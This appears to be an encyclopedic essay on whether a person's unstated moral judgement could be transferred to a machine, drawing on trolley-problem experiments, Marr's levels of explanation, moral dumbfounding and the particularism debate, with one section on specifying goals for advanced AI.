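# Whether a person's moral judgement can be extracted from their brain without being written down

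## The question and the terms it uses

Extracting a person's moral judgement would mean transferring their way of telling right from wrong to another system, such as a computer program or a robot, without first writing it down as rules. Psychologists are interested because people often judge an act confidently but cannot justify their judgement. Philosophers connect the subject to older questions about whether moral judgement follows rules at all and what it means for a brain to carry out a procedure. Designers of artificial agents want machines to respect what people care about, which nobody has managed to write down.

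### One judge and two cases

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked visitors to a website for their opinions of two stories about a runaway train.

In one scenario, a man named Ned is walking near the tracks when he sees a train with failed brakes heading for five men who cannot get clear in time. He is next to a switch that would divert the train onto a side track for a short stretch. A heavy man is standing on the side track with his back turned, and hitting him would slow the train enough for the five to escape. Ned can throw the switch, which kills the man and saves the five, or do nothing, in which case the five die.

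Oscar's story is almost word for word the same, except that the side track holds an actual heavy object, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. If Oscar throws the switch, the object slows the train and the five escape, but the man dies.

This report calls the woman the judge. She says that Ned may not throw the switch and that Oscar may. Each answer is a *verdict*, a person's judgement on one case. She can't explain why she treats the two men differently; the cases just seem different to her. She is hypothetical, but Hauser and colleagues found real people who answered as she does. Most people who judged both cases in one sitting gave the same answer to both.

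The two cases have the same switch, the same five men and the same single death, but they differ in whether saving the five depends on hitting the man. If he were not on the side track, nothing would slow the train in Ned's case and the five would die, whereas in Oscar's case they would still live. This difference matters under what philosophers call the principle of the double effect, which holds that harming someone for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the necessary means.

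If this difference reliably changes the judge's verdicts over many such pairs of cases, it is one of her *operative principles*, whether or not she can name it. An *expressed principle* is one a person offers when asked to justify a verdict, and the judge has none. If she had said "killing is wrong", that would have been an expressed principle, but a poor account of her verdicts, since Oscar's action would be wrong under it as well as Ned's.

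### Three claims

Whether anyone could transfer the judge's way of judging to another system depends on three claims, which people often treat as one.

- **The existence claim:** there is a procedure behind her verdicts. Her *moral algorithm* is that procedure, whatever its form, which takes her from a described situation to a verdict.
- **The location claim:** the procedure is in her brain.
- **The transfer claim:** someone can give the procedure to another system although she cannot state it. This is *extraction*.

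The existence claim has to mean that something in particular produces the judge's verdicts and would go on to produce verdicts on cases she has never met. It can't mean only that her verdicts fit some list that pairs each case with an answer, because any record of verdicts does, even one produced by tossing a coin. The claim would be false if her answers varied with her mood and the order of the questions, and nothing more stable produced them.

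The location claim could be false even if the existence claim is true. The person might settle hard cases by telephoning her brother, in which case part of the procedure would take place in his brain. More realistically, what she counts as "permissible" may depend on how her community uses the word, which examining her alone would not reveal. There is also a philosophical doubt about whether the physical facts about a brain determine which procedure it is carrying out.

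The transfer claim depends on the existence claim, since without a procedure there is nothing to transfer, but it does not depend on the location claim. A program trained on a long record of the judge's verdicts might learn her procedure, including the brother's part in it. Transfer could also fail even if her procedure were entirely inside her skull, because it might be impossible to read with any instrument or to work out from any practical number of verdicts.

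### Functions, algorithms and Marr's levels

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a proposal to study moral judgement in computational terms, uses "algorithm" much more broadly than most readers, who would think of a list of instructions. The term covers rules and formulas, but also mathematical models and processes that change as they learn from data. This broad sense is useful here because it does not require the judge to silently consult sentences in her head. If forty years of experience have adjusted the connections between her neurons so that some descriptions lead to "forbidden" and others to "permitted", that counts as an algorithm too.

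A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. The judge's function pairs Ned's case with "forbidden", Oscar's case with "permitted", and every other case she could judge with some verdict. It doesn't specify how she reaches those verdicts, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one procedure might start from the switch, follow the events that bring about the rescue, and return "forbidden" if harm to a person is among them. Another might start from the rescue and check the same events backwards. The two procedures take different steps but give the same verdict on every case.

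A different procedure evaluates the scene without the man and permits the act if the five would still survive. It also forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's, but it computes a different function. Suppose the man on the side track is heavy enough to slow the train by himself, and a boulder behind him would have slowed it if he hadn't been there. The procedures that follow events forbid the act because his body slows the train, but the procedure that leaves him out permits it, since the five would have survived anyway. The judge's verdicts on Ned and Oscar therefore don't determine which function she computes.

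The best-known scheme for separating such matters comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and illustrated them with a cash register. The level of *computational theory* covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition suits the way shops charge for goods. The level of the *algorithm* covers how it represents numbers and the steps it takes, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The level of *implementation* covers its physical form, which might be notched metal wheels or electronic circuits. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, but the physical implementation is different.

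For the judge, the computational theory covers which verdict goes with which case, and what the judging is for. The algorithm is the series of steps she follows to reach a verdict, perhaps working forwards from the switch or backwards from the rescue. The implementation is whatever her neurons do as she follows those steps. Philosophers also use *implementation* for the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out, and the location claim is about that relation.

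Marr originally listed four levels, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976). The extra level was one at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms, and he described the four as nearly independent. On his account, the problem to be solved determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. If the levels are that loosely connected, a complete record of the judge's verdicts would not settle which steps she took to reach them, and a great deal of information about her neurons might still leave her verdicts unclear.

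Marr came to this view through disappointment with research on single nerve cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists recorded from these cells and found some that responded to specific things, such as a small dark disc moving in front of a frog. Work published in 1972 reported a cell that responded to the sight of a hand. It seemed that more findings of this kind would eventually explain the brain. But Marr observed that finding a hand-detector did not allow anyone to program one. The discovery showed that such a cell existed, but not how to build it from simpler cells. Similarly, if a scanner showed a patch of the judge's brain becoming active whenever she forbade an act, that would be some evidence for the location claim, but it would hardly help an engineer build a machine that judged as she does.

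"Giving her procedure to another system" can also mean different things depending on the level. A system that matched her verdicts on every case, including new ones, would have her function. One that also reached them by the same steps would have her algorithm. A working copy of her brain would reproduce her down to some level of physical detail, though its makers might not understand any of it.

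Vision has since provided an encouraging precedent for transfer. Awad and colleagues point to artificial neural networks that sort images into a thousand categories more accurately than humans, and whose internal layers resemble the stages of human vision. These networks learned from examples, without anyone writing out the rules for recognising a cat. The parallel is imperfect because people can usually check a program's answer about a photograph by looking at the object itself, but they can check the judge's function only against the judge.

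### Knowing more than one can tell

Like the judge, people can often do something without being able to say how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he began from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that a person can recognise a friend's face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

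Polanyi described how police can produce a likeness of a suspect whom a witness cannot describe. The witness looks through pictures of noses, mouths and other features and picks out the ones that match, and the police assemble them into a fair likeness. This is a small, successful extraction, because knowledge has passed from the witness to the police without the witness putting it into words. But Polanyi noted that the witness also cannot say how she matches the features she remembers to the pictures.

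His other famous example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is the cyclist. To stay upright, a cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the turn must be four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

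"She cannot state it" may mean that this person cannot state the procedure now, or that no one ever could. The cyclist cannot state the rule she follows, but physicists have stated it. Philosophers have also stated a rule that the judge may be following, the principle of double effect. Her inability to state it is therefore no evidence for the much stronger thesis that her judgement is *uncodifiable*, meaning that no finite set of usable principles could capture it.

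Psychologists of morality have most often compared moral judgement to language. English speakers hear at once that "a red big balloon" is wrong, though most could not state the rule about the order of adjectives. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) takes its research programme from modern linguistics and proposes that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. The analogy is a hypothesis, but it would help explain the judge. She would follow the principle of the double effect without being able to state it, roughly as most English speakers follow the rule about adjectives.

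Tacit knowledge need not be sound or even consistent, and some of what an extraction would find perhaps shouldn't be called knowledge. Awad and colleagues give the example of doctors who must ration beds and ventilators during an epidemic. Written policies leave room for discretion, and doctors who use it often follow implicit principles that differ from one doctor to the next. They may not be aware of these principles, which may contradict each other. A learning program could search the records for the factors that influenced the doctors' decisions. People would then have to decide which of those factors were sound and which were mere bias.

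### Why designers of artificial agents took up the question

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that writing down moral standards, the obvious way to give them to a machine, would go badly if the machine were very capable. They imagine an enormously powerful genie that enforces, exactly and for ever, whatever moral theory someone gives it. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience. It might painlessly kill everyone if told to minimise human suffering, because no humans would be left to suffer. A modest-sounding rule such as "do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and defining it as pain in the nervous system leads to problems similar to those of maximising pleasure.

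The argument assumes a machine that is both immensely powerful and entirely literal. A weaker or less literal machine would do less damage with the same rule, but the rule would leave out just as much. The judge's verdicts show this kind of omission without assuming such a machine. "Never cause a death" would forbid what Oscar does, which she permits, and "Save as many as you can" would favour what Ned does, which she forbids. A rule that fits both verdicts has to mention the causal role of the man's death, and she could not have told the designer to include it.

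Some writers on AI therefore proposed *indirect specification*, which means defining a goal by referring to something that determines it, such as a person's judgement, instead of describing its content. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the safety of advanced AI, happens to illustrate the difference in his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. It describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles but cannot say what makes a heap correct. A reader may notice that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Someone building a machine for the pebble-sorters could describe the goal ("make heaps whose size is a prime number") or specify it indirectly ("make the heaps that these people would call correct"). A builder who hasn't found the pattern can still write the indirect version, but the machine then has more work to do.

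One form of the proposal derives the agent's moral goal from the state of human brains. The agent would learn that state from a very fine scan, or infer it from how people behave, rather than rely on people's own guesses about their morals. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Muehlhauser and Helm discuss, refers to what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In the judge's case, the simplest instruction would be to forbid whatever she would forbid. That instruction gives the right result for Ned, for Oscar, and for cases nobody has yet imagined, provided she would have a definite verdict on them.

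The instruction also doesn't specify what she would forbid. An agent could follow it by phoning her before every decision, without having extracted her judgement. Extraction requires the agent to be able to reach her verdict on Ned without her help.

The proviso about definite verdicts also matters. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous", in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote. He warned against assuming that we know what we want and merely cannot express it clearly. If he was right about the judge, a designer who refers to her judgement has not yet picked out a single goal for the machine, and a better scanner would not help.

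## Judging by principles one cannot state

If people reached moral verdicts by consulting principles, they should be able to say which ones. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose stage theory long dominated the psychology of moral development, more or less assumed that they could. He assigned people to stages by how they justified their answers to dilemmas, and so treated the principle they stated as the one they had used. Later experimenters recorded both verdicts and justifications and checked whether they matched.

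### Two pairs of cases on the web

The web study that included the Ned and Oscar cases ran from September 2003 to January 2004, and about 5,000 people took part. Hauser and colleagues also used a better-known pair of cases. Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, can turn it away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Frank, on a footbridge, can save the five only by shoving a large man into the train's path. Of the people who saw these cases first, 89% said Denise may turn the train and 11% said Frank may shove the man.

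That is a large gap, but it doesn't show which principle people used, because the cases differ in at least three ways. Frank uses the man as a means, pushes him bodily, and exposes him to a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Ned's and Oscar's cases differ only in whether the man is used as a means, and the gap between them is much smaller, with 56% permitting Ned's act and 72% permitting Oscar's. Whether the harm is a means or a side effect changes verdicts, but a majority permitted each act.

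The researchers then asked people who had permitted Denise's act and forbidden Frank's to explain why. They accepted any explanation that named a factual difference between the cases and claimed that the difference mattered. Only 30% of 330 explanations met this generous standard. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others said Denise's act was permissible because five lives outweigh one and Frank's was not because killing is wrong, without explaining why the first reason did not also excuse Frank. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but not by much (41%, compared with 27% for those who had not).

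Few people judged Ned and Oscar differently in a single sitting, so the researchers wrote again, an average of 20 weeks later, to people who had seen only one of the two and had given the judge's answer to it. Of the 207 who replied, 68 had now given both of the judge's verdicts. The researchers could use 23 of their explanations, and three of those were sufficient. With so small a sample, the true share of sufficient explanations could be anywhere from 2% to 34%.

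They discarded the other 45 because at least one coder found them blank or dependent on an added assumption, for example that a man's body cannot stop a train. For Denise and Frank they discarded 267 of 597 on the same grounds. But someone who believed that a man cannot stop a train would have had a good reason to condemn Ned, although that reason would apply to a different story from the one they were given. The long interval is also a problem, because some of the 68 may have changed their minds about such cases in the meantime and had no principle to report.

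### Three principles, tested one at a time

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles separately:

- **The action principle:** harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by failing to act.
- **The intention principle:** harm intended as a means is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. This is the double effect again.
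- **The contact principle:** harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them equally without it.

By "principle" they meant an operative principle, and they left open what in the mind makes people sensitive to it.

They wrote 18 pairs of stories, six for each principle, and the two stories in a pair differed in only one factor. In one story, Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the collision slows the boxcar and saves five people. Jeff's story is the same except that the man is already about to drop, and Jeff can let it happen by not pulling a lever. Frank pushes the man by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Evan's story differs from Jeff's only in action, from Frank's only in contact, and from Dennis's only in intention.

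On a website, 332 people rated the stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed reliably in the direction the principle predicts. The exception was a contact pair, where the difference was in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance.

The website then selected pairs of stories on which a participant's own ratings had followed the principle. Participants saw the two stories side by side, with a reminder of which act they had rated as more permissible, and had to explain why. A participant who had rated Evan and Dennis alike therefore never had to explain a difference between them. Because only one factor varied within each pair, the researchers knew what an adequate explanation had to account for. Earlier work lacked this check. Kohlberg, for example, had collected justifications but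 had no controlled record of what had influenced the verdicts.

Two coders classified 526 justifications. One justification could fall under several headings, so the columns below do not add up to 100%. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the coders agreed beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement.

| What the participant did | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs | Kappa |
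|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% | 0.77 |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their own verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Said they were unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% | 0.78 |
| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% | 0.67 |
| Added facts to the story or claimed a slip | 10% | 29% | 32% | 0.69 |

A justification counted as sufficient if it gave any factual difference that accounted for the person's ratings, even if it did not mention the principle under test. In practice, 95% of sufficient justifications relied on that principle. So most people could state the action principle, but most could not state the intention principle, although their ratings had just conformed to it.

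Most people could name physical contact as the difference between the cases, but quite a few then rejected it as a justification. One participant had apparently judged pushing a man to be worse than using a line to drop him, but then wrote that this view "is hard to justify now". People can therefore judge by a principle that they reject when they see it stated, which is a problem for anyone trying to copy their judgement faithfully.

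The kappa of 0.32 is low, since even "fair" agreement starts at 0.60 on the scale that Cushman and colleagues cite. The coders agreed on 89% of justifications, but they seldom found a failed principle, so they would have agreed on most justifications by chance. The 16% figure for intention pairs is therefore uncertain. This matters because a confident explanation that contradicts one's own verdicts would be the most striking sign that people do not know how they judge. The figures for sufficient justifications do not have this problem, although one coder was Cushman himself and the other was a colleague who knew the research.

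Some participants said that they had pressed the wrong button, and some presumably had. But slips should be equally common whatever principle a pair tests. Participants gave these alternative explanations for 5% of all the action pairs they judged and 9% of the intention and contact pairs, even though some of the same stories appeared in more than one kind of pair. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people made up at least some of the explanations because they could not find a real one.

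Random noise in the ratings may also explain some of the results. In five of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by half a point or less on the seven-point scale, while the differences for individual participants varied much more widely. A participant might have given Evan a 4 and Dennis a 5 for no particular reason, then truthfully reported seeing no difference between them. Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the rating difference in each pair, and people's justifications still varied with the principle, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 81% to 32%.

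### The misconduct finding against Hauser

Marc Hauser was an author of both studies, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had engaged in research misconduct. According to the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012), he had published fabricated data in a figure of a 2002 paper on rule learning by cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey species. Harvard had investigated him earlier. In a letter reproduced in Harvard Magazine's *FAS Dean Smith Confirms Scientific Misconduct by Marc Hauser*, the dean said that three publications needed correction or retraction, including the tamarin paper and one on how rhesus monkeys read human gestures. WBUR (2010) reported that the dean expected no further corrections from the allegations Harvard had examined. Hauser resigned in July 2011. In his settlement with the government, he neither admitted nor denied misconduct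 and accepted three years of supervision for federally funded health research, according to Retraction Watch's *Former Harvard psychology prof Marc Hauser committed misconduct in four NIH grants* (2012).

The papers named in these findings are about monkeys, not human moral judgement, so the findings do not concern the figures above. They also don't show that those figures are sound, because the investigators were examining particular allegations, not all of Hauser's work. It is more reassuring that Hauser's co-authors coded the justifications in both studies, and that Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, found the same three differences in verdicts among new participants. Hauser was not an author of that paper, though Cushman and Young thank him for guidance. It repeats only the findings on verdicts, not those on justifications.

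### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had reached a more radical conclusion by a different method. In 2000, he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about stories of offensive but supposedly harmless acts. In the best known, Julie and Mark, who are adult siblings, decide to have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When a student objected, the interviewer played devil's advocate and pointed out that no harm had come of it.

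Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) recount in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20% of the students said the siblings' act was acceptable at the start, and 32% did by the end. The other 68% kept their verdict, often after giving up one reason after another, and some said that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt took it as evidence that a flash of feeling produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards. The study became famous, but McHugh, McGann and colleagues pointed out in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) that it had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly replicated it.

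Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had reasons all along and didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its assurances were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the assurance that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 for the assurance that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the assurance that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to them.

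They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. Nobody who heard the counterargument changed their verdict, but they dropped nearly all their reasons. They had given about two each on average, and afterwards fewer than one in three students gave any. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason and just felt that it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded. Yet the interview had not changed what they believed, since all 21 also said that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, most explained that they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

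In a final study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their verdict. Among 53 students, 14 accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and also held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of the 14 had still condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one withdrew the verdict, one gave up the view that only harm matters, and one explained that he had been reporting the social norm, not his own opinion. This left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

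McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that a person who agrees with a reason offered by a researcher did not necessarily base their verdict on it. They also objected to the follow-up interviews. Four cases in 53 was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the number fell to one only after interviewers confronted people with their inconsistencies, which is a form of social pressure.

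They therefore set a stricter test for crediting someone with a reason. In one study, participants had to mention the reason unprompted and also endorse it later. In another, they also had to apply the harm reason consistently to other situations. Few people met all the conditions for harm, and some participants again admitted to having no reasons. In the last two studies of their 2017 paper, McHugh and colleagues had found that 20% and 16% of participants admitted this, or 32% and 24% counting those who merely declared that the act was wrong. The rate depended on the measure and on whether people faced an interviewer or a computer.

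Dumbfounding is probably real but much rarer than 68%, and any estimate depends on how much evidence researchers require before accepting that a person has a reason. The strict test may well require too much, because people can sincerely hold a reason but apply it unevenly or fail to write it on a form.

The dispute matters less for extraction than one might expect. Cushman and colleagues noted that the students' verdicts on Julie and Mark require no principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", which anyone who condemns the pair can state. The dumbfounded students could not defend that principle, whereas the people who rated Evan and Dennis differently could not identify the factor that had changed their ratings. A designer who wanted to reproduce the students' verdicts on incest could write down the rule without a defence of it. But most people could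 not tell the designer what rule to write for the intention principle.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that someone has switched their answer, and then explain the answer they never gave. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) demonstrated it in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with a paper questionnaire on moral opinions. After people had rated their agreement with each statement, the researchers used a conjuring trick to replace two of the statements with their opposites and leave the ratings in place, so that someone who had agreed with a claim now seemed to have agreed with its denial. The researchers asked participants to explain some of their ratings. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

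People may miss a reversed sentence simply because they read carelessly, and they would probably notice sooner if they cared deeply about the subject. But the arguments they gave supported the opposite of their original answers, so those arguments cannot have been reports of how they reached the original answers. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that the speaker used it to reach the judgement.

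Training in philosophy does not remove the problem. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene describe an experiment in which about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy judged a case of pushing a man and a case of throwing a switch, in either order, and then said whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect. Those who saw the switch case first were about 30% more likely to endorse it, and the effect was as strong among ethics specialists with doctorates. The order of the cases had influenced their verdicts, and they seem to have adopted a general principle to fit those verdicts.

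Even the action principle, which 81% of justifications could account for, may not be what people use when they judge. Cushman and Greene report a brain-imaging study of a region associated with applying explicit rules. If people excuse harmful omissions by applying a rule, those who excuse them most should show the most activity there. Instead, activity was highest in people who condemned omissions nearly as harshly as actions, as though treating the two alike took extra deliberate thought. One region in one study can't settle whether people apply the principle consciously, but the result fits a caution in the 2006 paper that the method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it, since people who give the right principle may have worked it out afterwards.

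### Where the distinctions come from

If the judge does not consciously apply the principle of double effect, she might still apply it unconsciously. Some psychologists, including John Mikhail, who proposed a moral grammar, hold that a specifically moral part of the mind distinguishes means from side effects. Cushman and Young proposed instead that people may see harm as more intended when it is a means than when it is a side effect, and as more caused by the agent when the agent acts than when the agent does nothing. A simple moral rule, such as "it is wrong to cause harm intentionally", would then produce the complicated pattern of verdicts without mentioning means or omissions.

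Testing this takes care because moral disapproval affects how people see causes. In an earlier study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Cushman and Young therefore also wrote versions of their stories in which nothing morally important happened. In the moral version of one story, a man rushing five patients to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff with a cord trailing from his car. In the non-moral version, he is late for the theatre and knocks down a rock.

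Twenty people rated the moral stories and another 20 rated the non-moral ones. In the non-moral stories, people still thought an agent who acted had caused the outcome much more than one who let it happen, and had intended it somewhat more. They thought an agent intended an outcome more when it was a means than when it was a side effect, but they did not think the agent had caused it more. Contact made no difference to either rating. Something other than judgements of cause and intention must therefore make pushing seem worse than pulling a lever, and Cushman and Young suggest it is emotion.

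Their next experiment removed intention or causation from stories about wrongdoing. When an attempted harm failed, people still judged the attempt worse if the harm would have been a means rather than a side effect (an average wrongness of 5.34 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale). When the harm was an accident, they judged means no worse than side effects. By contrast, they judged actions worse than omissions in accidents but not in failed attempts. These effects were modest but matched the account's predictions. A third experiment supported the causal half of the account. Judgements of punishment depend more on who caused a harm than judgements of wrongness do, and the gap between actions and omissions was wider when people assigned punishment (1.34 points) than when they judged wrongness (0.97).

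On this account, the judge need not have any rule about means and side effects. She thinks Ned intends the man's death more than Oscar does, much as she would think the theatregoer intended a rock to fall if its falling served his purpose. She also disapproves of intended harm. The intention principle correctly describes how her verdicts vary, but no one would find it stored in her brain.

People's failures to explain their judgements are good evidence that introspection gives them poor access to how they judge, at least for the intention principle, so a designer cannot rely on asking them. But these failures do not show that a hidden rule must produce the judgements that the stated rule cannot explain. Most people can guess a stranger's age fairly well, and grey hair reliably raises their guesses, but nobody supposes that they have an unconscious rule about how many years it adds. A factor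 can reliably affect verdicts through one rule, through several processes that also have other functions, or through habits formed over many past cases, and people would be equally unable to report any of these.

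## Whether moral judgement follows a procedure

There is a short argument that some procedure must produce the judge's verdicts. Her brain is a physical object with a finite number of parts, and the story about Ned reaches it as a finite string of words. Each state of her brain then leads to the next by physical law, perhaps with some chance involved, until she says "forbidden". A detailed enough description of her brain, together with the laws, would therefore determine what she says about any story, or at least how likely each answer is.

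The argument assumes that a computer could in principle calculate physical processes of this kind, which few people dispute. But it applies equally well to her taste in hats, or to someone whose moral verdicts depend on what they had for breakfast, so it doesn't establish the more stable procedure that the existence claim requires. The procedure it does establish is also as large as the brain. A human brain has about a hundred trillion connections between neurons. Reading out one number per connection, at one per second, would take about three million years, and the resulting list might contain nothing that looks like a principle.

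Suppose moral cases differed only in a hundred yes-or-no features. There would be about 10^30 possible cases, far more than the brain has connections, so a person cannot have a stored answer for each. If she still judges new cases in a stable way, she must be treating many of them alike.

Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, defends a version of what the thesis calls the Argument for Moral Grammar. According to this argument, people can judge an open-ended range of new cases, so an explanation of how they do it must appeal to abstract principles and to the mental representations those principles work on. But a neural network trained on examples also handles new cases without storing an answer for each, and it may contain nothing that anyone would call a principle. It therefore takes a further argument to show that a person who treats cases alike has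 principles.

### The case against codifying it

Some philosophers hold that no such argument can succeed. The two best-known sources are John McDowell's paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979) and the work of Jonathan Dancy, especially *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Dancy's position is called *moral particularism*, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles. Together, their case against codifying moral judgement goes roughly as follows:

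1. A good judge of moral matters gets new cases right reliably, not by luck.
2. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all.
3. Any principle that gives a feature a fixed role will therefore go wrong somewhere. Adding an exception does not cure this, because the exception will have exceptions too.
4. So no finite list of usable principles matches what the good judge does.
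5. This does not make her judgement erratic, because judging consistently does not require such a list.

McDowell starts from the first premise. He thinks of virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, and as more like seeing than calculating.

Dancy calls the second premise *holism* about reasons. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. Dancy argues that it is no longer any reason to do so if the borrower discovers that the friend stole the book from a library. A feature can also change from a reason for an act to a reason against it. The pleasure an act gives people usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's pleasure at a public hanging seems to make the event worse.

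For the third and fourth steps, McDowell asks the reader to imagine someone trying to reduce their moral outlook to rules. He thinks that however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike the person as wrong, even if they had not changed their mind.

The last step answers the worry that someone who follows no formula cannot be doing the same thing from case to case. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add two writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. Giving him a formula may not help, since he can misapply that too. Even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell sees no reason to demand a formula for kindness if even adding two doesn't ultimately rest on one.

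The weakest point is the move from holism to the absence of any finite list. Let *p* be the amount of pleasure an act gives, and let *c* be 1 if the pleasure is pleasure in someone's suffering and 0 otherwise. Then the rule

contribution = *p* × (1 − 2*c*)

counts innocent pleasure in favour of the act and cruel pleasure equally against it. The same feature switches sides, as holism says it can, and the rule fits on one line. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles for just this reason. A particularist can answer that cruelty is only one of the things that affect how pleasure counts, and that each of the others will need its own term. That may be so, but it is a prediction about how the list would grow. Philosophers' long record of failed definitions gives it some support, though not a proof.

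Dancy's holism is about reasons, and so about what is in fact right and wrong, whereas extraction concerns a person's verdicts, whether or not they are correct. A finite brain produces those verdicts, so a complete description of its neurons would be finite and would predict them. But nobody could apply that description to a case, or find in it any consideration they recognised. So if a person's judgement is uncodifiable, that is because any list that captured it would be unusable.

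### What learning from examples requires

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). A child learns the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then applies it to acts she hasn't been shown, and other people mostly understand her. This would be inexplicable if wrong acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. So there must be a pattern, and being competent with the word means being able to track it.

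If cases varied in thirty yes-or-no features, and every combination of features could make its own independent difference to the verdict, as the loosest holism would allow, a person would have more than a billion separate contributions to learn. Someone who judged one case a minute, day and night, for eighty years would judge only about 42 million cases. Nobody could learn to judge that way, so most combinations must make no difference of their own, or a difference that follows from something simpler.

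McDowell answers that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already has moral concepts. Unkind acts are alike in being unkind, and a description in other terms might never pick out the same acts. But this can't be a complete account of the judge, because she sees only ink on a page, and her brain must somehow get from that to "unkind".

Dancy's better answer is that learning a pattern need not mean learning a principle, and he has pointed to neural networks as an example. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, because a trained network does track a pattern. The remaining dispute is about how complicated the pattern is. A pattern with ten thousand interacting parts might be learnable from a childhood's worth of examples but useless to anyone who tried to write it out and follow it. Philosophical argument alone is unlikely to settle how complicated the judge's pattern is, because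 that depends on how people reach verdicts. There are three main accounts of how they do so.

### Moral grammar

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. An accurate description of either may need principles that go well beyond any that people would cite. John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, has developed the comparison most fully. In Mikhail's version, as Kürthy describes it, a specialised system in the mind applies a body of rules to a representation of an action and produces a moral judgement.

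The stories about Ned and Oscar don't contain the words "means" or "side effect", so the mind has to work out which is which before it can apply any rule about them. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail proposes that the mind does this in stages. It orders the events in time and works out which caused which. It marks some of them as bad, such as a death, and others as good, such as preventing one. It then assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that the agent is aiming at the good effects. The result is a tree diagram in which the trunk runs from the agent's movement to his goal and side effects branch off it.

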